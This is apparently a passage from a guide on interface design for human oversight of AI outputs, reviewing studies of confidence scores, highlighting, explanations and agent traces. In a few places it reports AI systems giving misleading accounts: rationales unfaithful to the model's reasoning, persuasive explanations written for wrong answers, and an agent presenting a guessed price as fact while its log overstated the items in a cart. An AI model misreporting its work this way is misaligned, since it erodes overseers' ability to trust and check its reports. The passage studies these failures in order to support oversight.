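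Participants' confidence was a poor indicator of whether they had caught a silent defect. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79 percent of the tasks where they left the defect in place. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Eye-tracking and heart-rate data did not reliably distinguish the two kinds of task.

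The success rate rose from 28 percent in the first round to 51 percent in the second, after participants had seen the results of their earlier solutions. They checked about as often as before but recognised more of the defects. Some of the improvement may come from suspicion rather than skill, as one participant said the results had made them think there might be a trap. A visible failure seemed to have a similar but brief effect. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The last figure comes from six people, so it is only suggestive.

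The tasks were short and used seeded errors, and results differed so much between tasks that 39 percent is not a general rate for code review. Participants did not fix 43 of the defects. In 34 cases they never obtained any evidence of the defect, in five they misread the evidence, and in four they recognised the problem but left it in place. In most cases, a clearer display of what was already on the screen would not have helped. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that tools could show what a passed check establishes and which requirements it leaves untested, though they did not try this. An error-and-cue table would supply that information, because it pairs each likely defect with the test that exposes it.

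### Errors without a usable cue

Once the table is complete, the designer can check for each row whether the named overseer can get the cue, understand it and act on it before the harm occurs. If the cue exists but is hard to reach, a better interface may help. For example, a coding tool could run the refund test automatically, and a hiring tool could play the doubtful part of a recording.

If the overseer cannot observe any cue to an error, no display will reveal it, and another safeguard is needed. In the hiring case, an employer who never takes on low-scoring applicants cannot learn which of them would have done well. It could interview some low scorers chosen at random and compare the later work of those it hires with that of its other hires. This would create the missing cue, but it takes interview time and may lead to some unsuitable hires. The employer could also restrict the system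 to jobs where it has evidence that the scores predict performance, or stop using it. A second manager watching the same screen would not help if both managers undervalue the same strength.

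## Showing how uncertain the system is

A confidence figure is among the easiest cues to display, because designers can get one for almost any output. But the figure usually comes from the same model as the output, so it is not an independent cue. The radiologist's tool already shows her a probability of haemorrhage. If it shows 3 percent for the scan with the fresh bleed, that amounts to 97 percent confidence in a wrong answer. Whether confidence figures help overseers depends on how the system computes them, how closely they match its actual accuracy and how people respond to them.

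### Where a confidence figure comes from

A classifier, such as the radiologist's tool, computes a probability for each possible answer, and the designer can display the highest one. These probabilities reflect the training data. If a new scanner makes the tool less accurate, its probabilities may stay as high as before.

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a probability for each token given the text before it. A low probability means that other tokens could easily have come next, but the chosen one may still be correct. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) points out that a model naming a new variable in a program has many good options, so any one name has a low probability. *SpanUQ* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Marie Curie was a Polish physicist who won the Nobel Prize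 in 1901". The word "physicist" gets a moderately uncertain score because it is hard to predict, but the error is the year, which should be 1903.

A language model can also assign high probability to the words of a badly reasoned answer. *When an LLM is apprehensive about its answers* (2025) examines entropy, a measure of how widely the probability is spread over the possible tokens. Entropy identified wrong answers much better on questions that needed little or no reasoning than on those that needed more, so it mainly reveals missing knowledge.

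Another method is to have the model answer the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues generated 20 extra answers to each question and used a second language model to check whether each one supported or contradicted each claim in the original. A claim's uncertainty score is the share of contradictions among the answers that either supported or contradicted it. Sampling methods like this need 10 to 20 times as much computing as a single answer. They can also give a correct claim a high uncertainty score because its phrasing varies, and a wrong claim a low one because the model repeats it every time.

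The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is. This can be done without access to token probabilities, but the reply is generated text like the rest of the model's output. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) cites research that found these stated confidence levels less accurate than the model's internal probabilities.

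### Checking the figure against the record

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of outputs that prove correct. For example, if a system labels 100 outputs "90% confident" and 78 are correct, the label overstates the system's reliability by 12 points. An overseer who believes the label would expect 10 errors when there are 22. With 100 outputs, chance typically moves the result by about 4 points, so it is unlikely to explain the gap, but ten outputs would be too few to tell.

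The expected calibration error (ECE) combines such gaps into one number. The designer sorts the outputs into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap in each bin and averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |confₘ − accₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of outputs in bin m, N is the total number of outputs, confₘ is the average stated confidence in the bin, and accₘ is the share of its outputs that were correct. Suppose the system also labels 100 outputs "60% confident" and 66 are correct. The ECE is ½ × 0.12 + ½ × 0.06, or 0.09. Over all 200 outputs, the average stated confidence is 75% and 72% are correct, so comparing only the averages would make the labels look nearly right. Designers should look at each bin, especially the most confident one, because overseers have the least reason to check its outputs.

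A well-calibrated confidence score can still be useless for finding errors. If a system is right 78 percent of the time and labels every output "78% confident", its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, but the label doesn't help anyone tell wrong outputs from right ones. How well scores separate the two is usually measured by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen correct output has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that published values for realistic factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85, so a wrong answer scores higher than a right one in 15 to 30 percent of pairs.

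### Frequencies, phrases and percentages

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) tested a confidence score worded as a frequency. They asked 72 online workers to predict from census data whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made their own prediction and then chose whether to use the AI's instead. Half of them also saw how often the AI was right about similar people, for example "8 times out of 10". The researchers cited evidence that people understand frequencies better than probabilities, but did not compare the two.

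Without the AI's confidence score, participants used its prediction about equally often at every confidence level. When they saw the score, they used the prediction considerably more often if confidence was above 80 percent, even if they had to make that choice without seeing the prediction. But their accuracy did not improve significantly. Participants alone were right 65 percent of the time and the AI was right 75 percent of the time, but both did worst on the same cases, so people who distrusted an uncertain prediction had no better answer of their own. With only nine people in each combination of conditions, the study could have missed a modest improvement.

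People often have only the wording of a language model's answer to help them judge whether it is right. Steyvers and colleagues tested how well people do this in experiments with 301 participants, using GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, which newer models have since overtaken. Participants read the models' answers and explanations and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. The models' internal scores separated right answers from wrong ones with AUCs of about 0.75 to 0.78, where 0.5 is chance. Participants' estimates had AUCs of only 0.59 to 0.60, and on multiple-choice questions they generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

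The researchers then varied the explanations. Some began with "I am not sure", some with "I am somewhat sure" and some with "I am sure", regardless of the internal score. Participants' confidence rose with the certainty of the phrase and the length of the explanation, although longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers kept only the judgements in which the phrase matched the internal score, participants' calibration and AUC improved. The researchers selected these judgements from existing data and did not run a live test, but the result suggests that such phrases help if software chooses them based on a measured score.

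The exact wording matters too. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty did.

Matching the phrase to the score did not make the multiple-choice participants' own answers more accurate, because most lacked the specialist knowledge to improve on the model. That lack of knowledge matters less for an overseer who only has to flag doubtful outputs for someone else to resolve. Results from laypeople may also understate how much the same score could help a radiologist, who can go back to the images.

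Percentages had less effect in Villavicencio and colleagues' own experiment. 192 Americans without medical jobs answered eight yes-or-no medical questions with the help of prepared AI answers, half of them wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web. One group saw a bar with a single uncertainty percentage for the whole answer. This group was slightly less confident in its own answers than a group that saw no uncertainty information, but the two did not differ significantly in how often they agreed with the AI, how much they checked, how long they took or how often they were right. The percentages came from the model's written estimates of its own uncertainty, and some participants noticed that the percentages did not always match the quality of the answers.

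A system can also withhold answers it is unsure of, so that they don't mislead the overseer. But if its confidence scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones well, it will withhold many right answers too. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* gives the example of a model that must discard over half of its correct answers to cut its error rate from 25 to 5 percent. Out of 1,000 questions, the overseer would get fewer than 400 answers and have to handle the remaining questions unaided. The same trade-off arises when an organisation uses confidence scores to decide which cases a person sees.

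### Highlighting doubtful passages

Highlights show people where to look for errors, which a single percentage cannot do. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), an early randomised experiment with an AI search tool, colour-coded highlighting of doubtful information led users to spot errors substantially more often and make more accurate decisions.

Vasconcelos and colleagues found that the benefit of highlighting depended on how the highlighted tokens were chosen. They gave 30 programmers three short tasks, each with a flawed AI-written solution to correct within ten minutes. Each programmer did one task without highlights, one with the lowest-probability tokens highlighted, and one with highlights from an "edit model", which marked the tokens that other programmers were most likely to change.

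| | No highlights | Low-probability tokens | Edit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time, minutes | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| Unit tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Highlighted tokens left unchanged | – | 74% | 35% |

The low-probability highlights gave no benefit on any measure. They often fell on correct code, and one programmer saw so many that they ignored all of them. Programmers worked about 10 percent faster with the edit model's highlights than with the low-probability ones, but the differences in tests passed could be due to chance. The edit model had an unrealistic advantage, because the researchers built it from corrections that six other programmers had made to the same solutions. A commercial tool would have to predict edits to code that nobody had corrected yet.

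In interviews, the programmers preferred shading to exact probabilities, which they found distracting. They disliked a single score for the whole program because it did not help them find the fault. Several also wanted to know why the tool had marked a token, since they could not tell from a highlight whether to delete the token, change it or add something.

Later experiments give little reason to expect highlighting to work in general. Villavicencio and colleagues showed another group of participants the same medical answers with words shaded red according to their token probabilities. These participants agreed with the AI 73 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the group without uncertainty information. They were no more accurate, and their agreement did not track the AI's correctness significantly better. The shading seems to have made people less ready to object without making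 them better at recognising errors. Some found it a useful guide to what needed checking, while others called it "visual noise". Each display used a different kind of score, so the test could not separate the effect of highlighting from the effect of the score behind it.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) found that highlighting uncertainty made participants less likely to adopt an AI's numerical estimates with almost no changes. The experiment also included law-school admission questions, and the results differed enough between the two tasks that the paper cautions against applying them to other tasks.

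More accurate highlights may not solve the problem. *QE4PE* (2025) tested highlights with professional translators correcting machine translations. Highlights made by people gave only limited gains over automatic ones, and the effects on speed and quality varied with the subject, the language and how fast the translator worked. Highlights can also save time but leave many errors undetected. *HoT* (2025) tested highlights that link an answer to facts in the question. Users spent nearly 25 percent less time checking, but correctly judged only about 55 percent of the wrong answers.

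### Errors the system is confident about

A tool that highlights doubtful passages leaves most of the text unmarked, and a reader may assume that the unmarked passages are sound. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues provide figures for how risky that would be. Five people outside the research team checked 2,000 claims written by Qwen3-14B, a fairly small language model, against sources such as Wikipedia and official records. The table compares their verdicts with the uncertainty scores from repeated sampling. The last column is calculated from the other two.

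| Uncertainty score | Claims | Share wrong | Number wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 1,562 | 5.8% | 91 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 122 | 36.1% | 44 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 66 | 47.0% | 31 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 81 | 72.8% | 59 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 169 | 87.6% | 148 |

The scores are informative, since the share of wrong claims rises at every step. But a display that marked every claim scoring 0.5 or more would mark 291 claims, of which 226 were wrong, and leave another 147 wrong claims unmarked. An overseer who checked only the marked claims would miss at least 39 percent of all the errors, however careful they were. The model made most of the unmarked errors consistently, so taking more samples would not expose them.

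It is harder to establish whether highlights draw people away from unmarked errors. In the programming experiment, the edit model's highlights do not seem to have reduced editing of unmarked code. Participants left 87 percent of unmarked tokens unchanged when they had these highlights, and 79 percent of all tokens unchanged when they had none. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 79 percent includes the tokens that most needed changing. A rough calculation from Vasconcelos and colleagues' averages puts the figure without those tokens at about 87 percent too.

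There is weak evidence of the danger from one of the tasks. The edit model marked a single extra "0", and deleting it made the program pass its tests but left a fault in a case that the tests did not cover. Three of the nine programmers with these highlights submitted that version, about the same proportion as in the other groups, but they took 6.8 minutes on average, compared with 9.1 for those with low-probability highlights and 7.5 for those with none. These samples are far too small to support a firm conclusion.

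There is better evidence that an uncertainty display can lead people to check less. Villavicencio and colleagues showed a fourth group a diagram of the AI's reasoning with an uncertainty score for each step. This group followed links on 32 percent of questions and searched the web on 25 percent, compared with 56 and 34 percent for the group without uncertainty information. Participants seem to have treated the diagram as a check, although the same model produced both the scores and the answers.

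To notice the problem, a designer has to measure separately how many marked and unmarked errors overseers find. In an invented example, a tester plants 100 errors in a set of reports, and the tool marks 60 of them. Without highlights, overseers find half of each kind, 50 in all. With highlights, they find 51 of the 60 marked errors but only 12 of the 40 unmarked ones. The new display looks like a success because the total rises to 63, even though overseers now miss 28 unmarked errors instead of 20, and nothing else on the screen would reveal those errors.

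Once the tool is in use, the designer can have someone check a random sample of unmarked passages against outside sources, as Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues did. It also helps to know which passages readers would doubt without any marks. In a study described in *U-Lens* (2026), participants highlighted the passages of AI-written text that seemed uncertain to them and explained why. A designer could run the same exercise before turning on the system's highlights, then see which doubts disappear afterwards.

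Marking more text helps only up to a point. If the display in the table's example marked every claim that scored at least 0.2, it would mark 56 more errors but also 91 more correct claims, and 91 errors would still be unmarked. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues suggest combining repeated sampling with signals from inside the model, which may show uncertainty that the sampled text doesn't.

Designers can also add cues that do not depend on the model's confidence. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that participants relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contained inconsistencies, and suggests software that detects and highlights these. A tool could also mark passages where a mistake would be serious, such as the dose in an AI-written discharge letter, so that a nurse always checks them. Buyers of software advertised as detecting "hallucinations" (a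 language model's false statements) should ask whether it does more than measure uncertainty. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) examined papers on the subject from five major venues and found that only 23 percent distinguished detecting hallucinations from measuring uncertainty.

Instead of leaving a passage unmarked, the tool could label it "no doubt detected" or "checked against the patient's record", although someone would need to test whether readers notice the difference. Even a perfectly worded score would not be enough for the radiologist whose tool is confident and wrong. A rule requiring her to open the images of every patient with a recent head injury, whatever the score, would at least give her a chance to see the bleed.

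## Showing reasons and evidence for an output

If an AI tool reports only a 3 percent probability of haemorrhage, a radiologist cannot examine the basis for that score. If the tool also showed what in the scan led to the score, she might see that it was wrong. Designers call almost any such addition an explanation, whether it describes how the system reached its output or gives evidence that the output is correct. People who have to catch errors mostly need the evidence, but most explanation methods describe how the system reached its output.

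### How the main kinds of explanation work

A heat map colours the parts of an image that most affected the output. Software can calculate how much the model's score would change if each pixel changed slightly, or it can cover each patch in turn and rerun the model. If covering a patch cut the predicted probability of haemorrhage from 80 to 30 percent (invented numbers), that patch would get a strong colour. Some tools draw a box around the suspect region instead. Both displays show the overseer where to look, but not why the region raised the score.

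For tables and text, feature weights similarly list how far each input pushed the score up or down. If a model just adds up weighted inputs, these are the weights it actually uses. For more complex models, a method called LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the case, records the model's output for each and fits a weighted sum to the results, so its weights only approximate how the model works. Feature weights could show a loan officer that an applicant's postcode counted heavily, which may point to discrimination, but not whether the applicant will repay.

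Software can show the overseer past cases that the model represents in nearly the same way, or a typical example of the predicted diagnosis. The overseer can then judge whether the resemblance is medically relevant or comes from something like the make of scanner. A counterfactual is a slightly changed input that would have produced a different output. For example, if a counterfactual shows that an applicant would have passed the hiring threshold just by speaking for longer, the manager learns that longer answers raise the score.

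A language model can also write a rationale, which it generates in the same way as the answer. Links to sources have an advantage over rationales because the linked page exists independently of the model. In many products, software searches the web or a document store and adds what it finds to the model's input. A linked page may still not support the claim. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* cites earlier research that found frequent inaccurate links and unsupported statements in the answers of popular AI search engines.

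### Whether explanations expose errors or make them persuasive

The argument for showing explanations is that they let an overseer spot bad reasoning. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of a model that diagnoses lung cancer from a CT scan but highlights an artefact outside the lung. A radiologist who saw that would have good reason to doubt the diagnosis. The objection is that explanations for wrong answers usually look reasonable too, and people are more likely to agree with an answer when they see a reason for it.

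In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested this with 1,626 online workers. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the US law-school admission test. The researchers chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as an unaided person, so that each could correct the other. Everyone with AI help saw the AI's answer and confidence. Some also saw an explanation, which was highlighted text for the reviews and a short written argument for the logic questions.

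On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 percent of the time and the AI 84 percent. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89 percent of the time, and those who also saw the most influential words highlighted were right 88 percent of the time. Adding explanations to the answer and confidence did not significantly improve accuracy in any of the tasks. When the AI was wrong, explanations made participants less accurate on the beer reviews and logic questions but about 5 percent more accurate on the book reviews. Bansal and colleagues suggest that explanations helped on the book reviews because most people could easily see the AI's mistakes there. If so, explanations are most dangerous when the overseer would find the case hard to judge alone.

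One of the researchers prepared the arguments for the logic questions, including those for wrong answers. That part of the experiment therefore measures the effect of well-written arguments, which language models can now write for almost anything. Participants also liked some explanations that did not make them more accurate. On the logic questions, 63 percent of those who saw arguments adapted to the AI's confidence found its help useful, compared with 45 percent of those who saw only the confidence score, so a designer who relied on a satisfaction survey would have chosen the arguments.

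These explanations may have failed because they hid the AI's faults. In a 2023 experiment published in JAMA, Jabbour and colleagues used some that showed the faults. According to The Hospitalist, 457 clinicians assessed patients with acute respiratory failure for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. About half of them saw explanations with the AI's predictions. Healthcare Dive reports that a standard model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points over the clinicians' baseline, or by 4.4 points with image-based explanations. Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that predictions from systematically biased models, which the clinicians also saw, reduced accuracy by 11.3 points and that explanations did not reduce the harm.

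The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* notes that the biased models' explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The cue was on the screen, but the clinicians missed it or did not understand it. A coloured patch over bone is hard to interpret because the clinician has to work out that the model is using bone density and that bone density is irrelevant to pneumonia.

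### Checking the answer instead of the reasoning

To settle the dispute, Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. On this view, it hardly matters for a single decision whether the explanation accurately describes the model's reasoning.

Fok and Weld's main example is a maze. If an AI reports that there is a route to the exit, a person can check this only by solving the maze. If the AI also draws the route, the person can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. Fok and Weld compare this to NP-complete problems in computer science, whose solutions are slow to find but quick to check.

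Easy checking can make even a poor AI useful. In another of their examples, an AI classifies 10 percent of images correctly and a person classifies 80 percent correctly. If the person can always tell when the AI is right, they can accept those answers and classify the rest themselves, which raises their accuracy to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82 percent.

Saving time is harder, because checking takes time and wrong answers still have to be redone. Suppose checking an answer takes v minutes, redoing the task takes r minutes, and the AI is right a fraction a of the time. A person who checks every answer and redoes the wrong ones spends v + (1 − a)r minutes per task on average, which is less than r only if v < a × r. If the task takes ten minutes, a check must take less than nine minutes when the AI is right 90 percent of the time, and less than one minute when it is right 10 percent of the time.

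The same form of explanation may let people check an AI's output in one task but not in another. If an AI answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopaedia, the reader can confirm the answer at a glance. If it calls a film review positive and highlights the praise for the special effects, the reader still has to read the rest, which may end by calling the film terrible. Some explanations also allow checking in only one direction. A route drawn through a maze can confirm that the maze has an exit, but if the route crosses a wall, the maze may still have one. Likewise, a box around a reported bleed lets a radiologist check that finding, but when the tool reports no bleed, it has no box to show the radiologist.

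Fok and Weld collected 29 results from earlier studies. By their count, explanations let people check the AI's answer in five, and in all five the person and AI together outperformed either one alone. They also did so in three of the other 24, but in those three they did so even when the person saw only the AI's answer and confidence, without an explanation.

The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld judged for themselves which explanations made answers checkable, so an independent rater might find a weaker pattern. Their standard of success is also higher than an overseer needs, because an explanation could help people catch more errors and still leave them less accurate than a very good AI. For some tasks, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, nobody can verify the answer when it is given.

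### Boxes and heat maps in radiology

Explanations are harder to check for medical images than for mazes, because a doctor needs skill to judge a marked region. In a 2022 online experiment, 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each diagnosed eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI. They had to open each X-ray before seeing the advice, which was right for six and wrong for two. Some physicians saw a box around the region the advice was based on, and the others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis next to the patient's.

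| | Box on the patient's X-ray | Typical X-ray for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses when the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Correct diagnoses when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Average time on the advice when it was right | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Average time on the advice when it was wrong | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

The difference with correct advice is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference with wrong advice could be. Boxes led physicians to agree with the AI faster, whether it was right or wrong. There is no sign that physicians who saw boxes rejected more of the bad advice, as they should have if the boxes had mainly helped them verify it. However, two wrong cases per person may have been too few to reveal such an effect. Every physician saw some kind of explanation, so the experiment did not test whether either kind was better than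 none.

A smaller experiment tested the effects of boxes and of keeping the AI's results on file. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, had radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart and decide which patients needed a follow-up CT scan. In three sessions, the radiologists saw made-up AI results, which were wrong for the same 12 X-rays each time. The researchers told them whether the hospital would keep or delete these results. In the last session, a box marked the suspect region on every X-ray that the AI had called abnormal.

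| | No AI | Results kept | Results deleted | Results kept, with box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed where the AI missed them (4 X-rays) | 2.7% | 33.0% | 26.7% | 20.7% |
| Needless follow-ups where the AI gave a false alarm (8 X-rays) | 51.4% | 86.0% | 80.5% | 80.5% |

The radiologists missed fewer cancers in the session with boxes, but checking the boxes can't explain this, because X-rays that the AI called normal had no boxes. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on the other X-rays saved effort, which the radiologists could then spend on the unmarked ones. Practice could also explain the improvement, because the session with boxes always came last. The analysis covered only five radiologists, so the fall from 33.0 to 20.7 percent amounts to only two or three readings out of 20. The improvement on false alarms, where a radiologist could check the box directly, could be due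 to chance.

Radiologists ordered slightly fewer needless follow-ups when they thought the hospital would delete the AI's results. This difference was statistically significant, but the difference in missed cancers was not. A doctor who overrules a result on file leaves a record that may count against them later, so keeping results may make overseers less willing to object without changing what they see. But if the results are deleted, the safety officer can't use them to work out the tool's monthly miss rate.

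There is little evidence that adding a heat map to the AI's answer helps. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain MRI scans. They were right 82.5 percent of the time on their own, 87.7 percent with the AI's prediction, and 88.5 percent with both the prediction and a heat map. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant. The review also reports that 118 people found counterfactual images more understandable, trustworthy and satisfying than two kinds of feature marking. These participants were not medical experts, and their ratings do not measure whether they caught more errors.

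Buyers should also check whether a study included wrong advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only correct advice. When all the advice is correct, an explanation that persuades people to agree with everything looks as good as one that helps them verify the advice.

### Links and contradictions in written answers

The experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* separates persuasion from verification more clearly. Its 308 participants each answered eight hard factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. A fictitious AI that was wrong half the time gave them answers with a written explanation, three links, both or neither. The table's last two columns, sensitivity and criterion, are calculated from the other figures.

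| Shown with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.8% | 32.8% | −0.33 | 0.61 |
| Explanation | 17.2% | 21.8% | −0.17 | 0.86 |
| Links | 31.8% | 26.6% | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Explanation and links | 23.1% | 20.1% | 0.10 | 0.79 |

The negative values of d′ mean that participants rejected right answers more often than wrong ones, because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations mainly made participants less willing to reject answers, whether right or wrong. Links helped participants tell wrong answers from right ones, although their performance remained close to guessing. Participants rejected far fewer wrong answers when they saw links with an explanation than when they saw links alone.

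Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link, and at least one link was opened in only 26 percent of the cases where links were available. When participants opened a link, they rejected 37.0 percent of the wrong answers and took 2.11 minutes per question, compared with 24.2 percent and 1.08 minutes when they did not. Part of this gap may be due to differences between people who open links and people who don't. The linked pages were real and mostly accurate, and the researchers warn that bad links could do harm by making an answer look well supported.

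Some explanations contained enough information for a reader to see that the answer was wrong. One explanation for the Brazil question included the claim that more than two-thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. A reader could divide these and get about half. Participants rejected 30.3 percent of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 16.7 percent when it was consistent. This supports Fok and Weld's view, but participants still accepted most of the wrong answers with self-contradictory explanations.

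The format of a written explanation also affects how specialists use AI advice. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* summarises a 2026 experiment by Spitzer and colleagues with radiologists who used a language model's advice. The radiologists made the most accurate diagnoses and relied on the advice more appropriately when it included step-by-step reasoning. A list of possible diagnoses, a familiar format in medicine, made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions. This may be because each reasoning step mentions a finding they can look for in the image, while a list gives them little to check.

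### Why a rationale may not describe the model's reasoning

A language model's rationale for an answer need not match the computation that produced the answer. To prepare materials for *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, researchers asked GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to explain why each of 12 wrong answers was correct. It gave an explanation for every one, and only three of the explanations contradicted themselves. The paper also cites earlier research that found such explanations are often unfaithful to the model's process and easy to manipulate.

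Users may not realise that a chatbot's explanation doesn't necessarily describe how it reached its answer. In a preliminary study with 16 ChatGPT users, nine thought that its replies described, at least to some extent, how it had reached its answers. Some gave the step-by-step layout as their reason.

An unfaithful rationale can still help an overseer judge a single decision if it contains statements the overseer can check. Fok and Weld compare this to the way a person might find an answer by intuition and then work out a justification. However, if a hiring model's rationales never mention gender, someone auditing the whole system cannot conclude that gender had no effect on the scores. The same caution applies to the plans that an AI agent writes as it works.

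### Choosing evidence for each kind of error

The designer can now add a column to the error-and-cue table for the evidence that would let the overseer check each output. The times for boxes and links come from the experiments above, and the other entries are estimates.

| Error | Evidence to show | How the overseer checks it | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool reports a bleed that is not there | Box around the region | Examines the region | About 20 seconds per image |
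| The tool misses a bleed | The whole scan | Reads it as if there were no AI | As long as an unaided reading |
| A written answer misstates a fact | Link to the supporting passage | Compares the passage with the claim | About one extra minute per answer |
| A conclusion does not follow from its figures | The figures and each step | Repeats the calculation | Seconds for one step, longer for a chain |
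| A score depends on something irrelevant | Feature weights or counterfactuals from many cases | Technician looks for a pattern | Hours per audit |
| A prediction about a person proves wrong | Later outcomes | Technician compares them with the scores | Months or years before there is anything to read |

Reading time limits how much evidence an overseer can use. If someone reviews, say, 120 AI answers a day, opening a link for each would add about two hours. Few employers will allow that, so the designer could show the supporting sentence next to each high-risk claim and leave the other links one click away. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* suggests placing sources above the explanation, because a good explanation may discourage readers from opening them. A tool could also hide the explanation until the overseer has opened the source, but someone would need to test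 whether overseers then read the source or just click past it.

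## Showing what a system has done over time

Boxes, links and rationales help an overseer check a single output. An AI agent may take dozens of actions before it produces one, and a mistake in any of them can spoil the result, so its overseer needs a trace, a record of the agent's plans, actions and results. A scoring tool may produce hundreds of outputs a day and have a fault that no single output reveals. Its overseer needs a dashboard that follows many outputs over days and weeks. Overseers don't have time to read everything these displays could contain, so the designer has to decide what to leave out.

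### Ways to lay out a trace

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested several layouts with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research prototype that browses the web and runs code for its user. One task was to work out how much a family with children aged 5 and 2 would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets for four visits. The agent had to find the prices, decide which ones applied to each person and do the arithmetic.

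A full step list contains every action, with the agent's stated reasons and screenshots of the pages it visited. If the agent guessed a child's ticket price, the list includes the guess, but the overseer may need several minutes to find it. A summary takes seconds to read, but a guessed price may look the same as a real one. A flowchart shows the main actions as boxes joined by arrows. A missing stage is easy to spot, but the flowchart doesn't show whether the agent carried out each stage properly.

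The designer can also organise the trace around the answer. One way is to cite evidence, so that the overseer can click on a claim to see the screenshot that supports it. However, the overseer can check the claim only against pages that the agent chose to visit. Another way is to add a checklist. It lists the requirements that a correct answer must meet, such as using a 5-year-old's price for the older child. It also lists the assumptions the agent made where the user had not specified something, such as that the family lives outside Washington State. A checklist can expose an assumption that the overseer would not have thought to question, but a person or a program has to write it, and may tick a requirement that the agent did not meet.

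### What people missed in a full trace

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues began with the prototype's existing interface, which listed the agent's actions and summarised groups of them. Twelve employees of a large technology company ran three tasks at once and could correct the agent as it worked. In the finished attempts, the person and agent together got wrong one of nine pizza orders, five of ten lists of tuna recipes and ten of twelve answers to the aquarium question.

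In the aquarium task, the agent's most common error was to estimate the youth price when it could not find it, which happened in six attempts. Three participants noticed, but none arrived at the right answer. In the failed pizza order, the log showed three items added to the cart, and the participant believed it, although the cart in the browser held only two.

Many participants looked mainly at the final answer, or opened the trace only when something in the answer seemed wrong. They could catch visible errors this way, but not a plausible figure based on a guess. Participants also found the trace repetitive and hard to return to after doing something else. One noticed that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and decided to trust it anyway.

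Even a perfect trace would not have settled every case, because participants disagreed about what counted as correct. Three people noticed that the aquarium charged different prices on different days. One wanted to use the average price, one the highest and one the weekend price.

### Flowcharts, citations and checklists compared

The researchers then made flowcharts, checklists and cited evidence by hand for tasks the agent had already finished. Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part before, judged whether the agent's answers were correct. Each layout had its own three tasks, two with wrong answers and one with a right one. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

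| | Flowchart | Cited evidence | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 9 of 23 (39%) | 12 of 23 (52%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| Right answers recognised | 11 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Average time on wrong answers | 427 seconds | 294 seconds | 542 seconds |

The checklist did best, but it beat the flowchart by only six judgements, and its tasks may have been easier. For some tasks, the researchers also accepted "insufficient information" as a correct response. People took longest with the checklist, so part of its advantage may come from slower reading.

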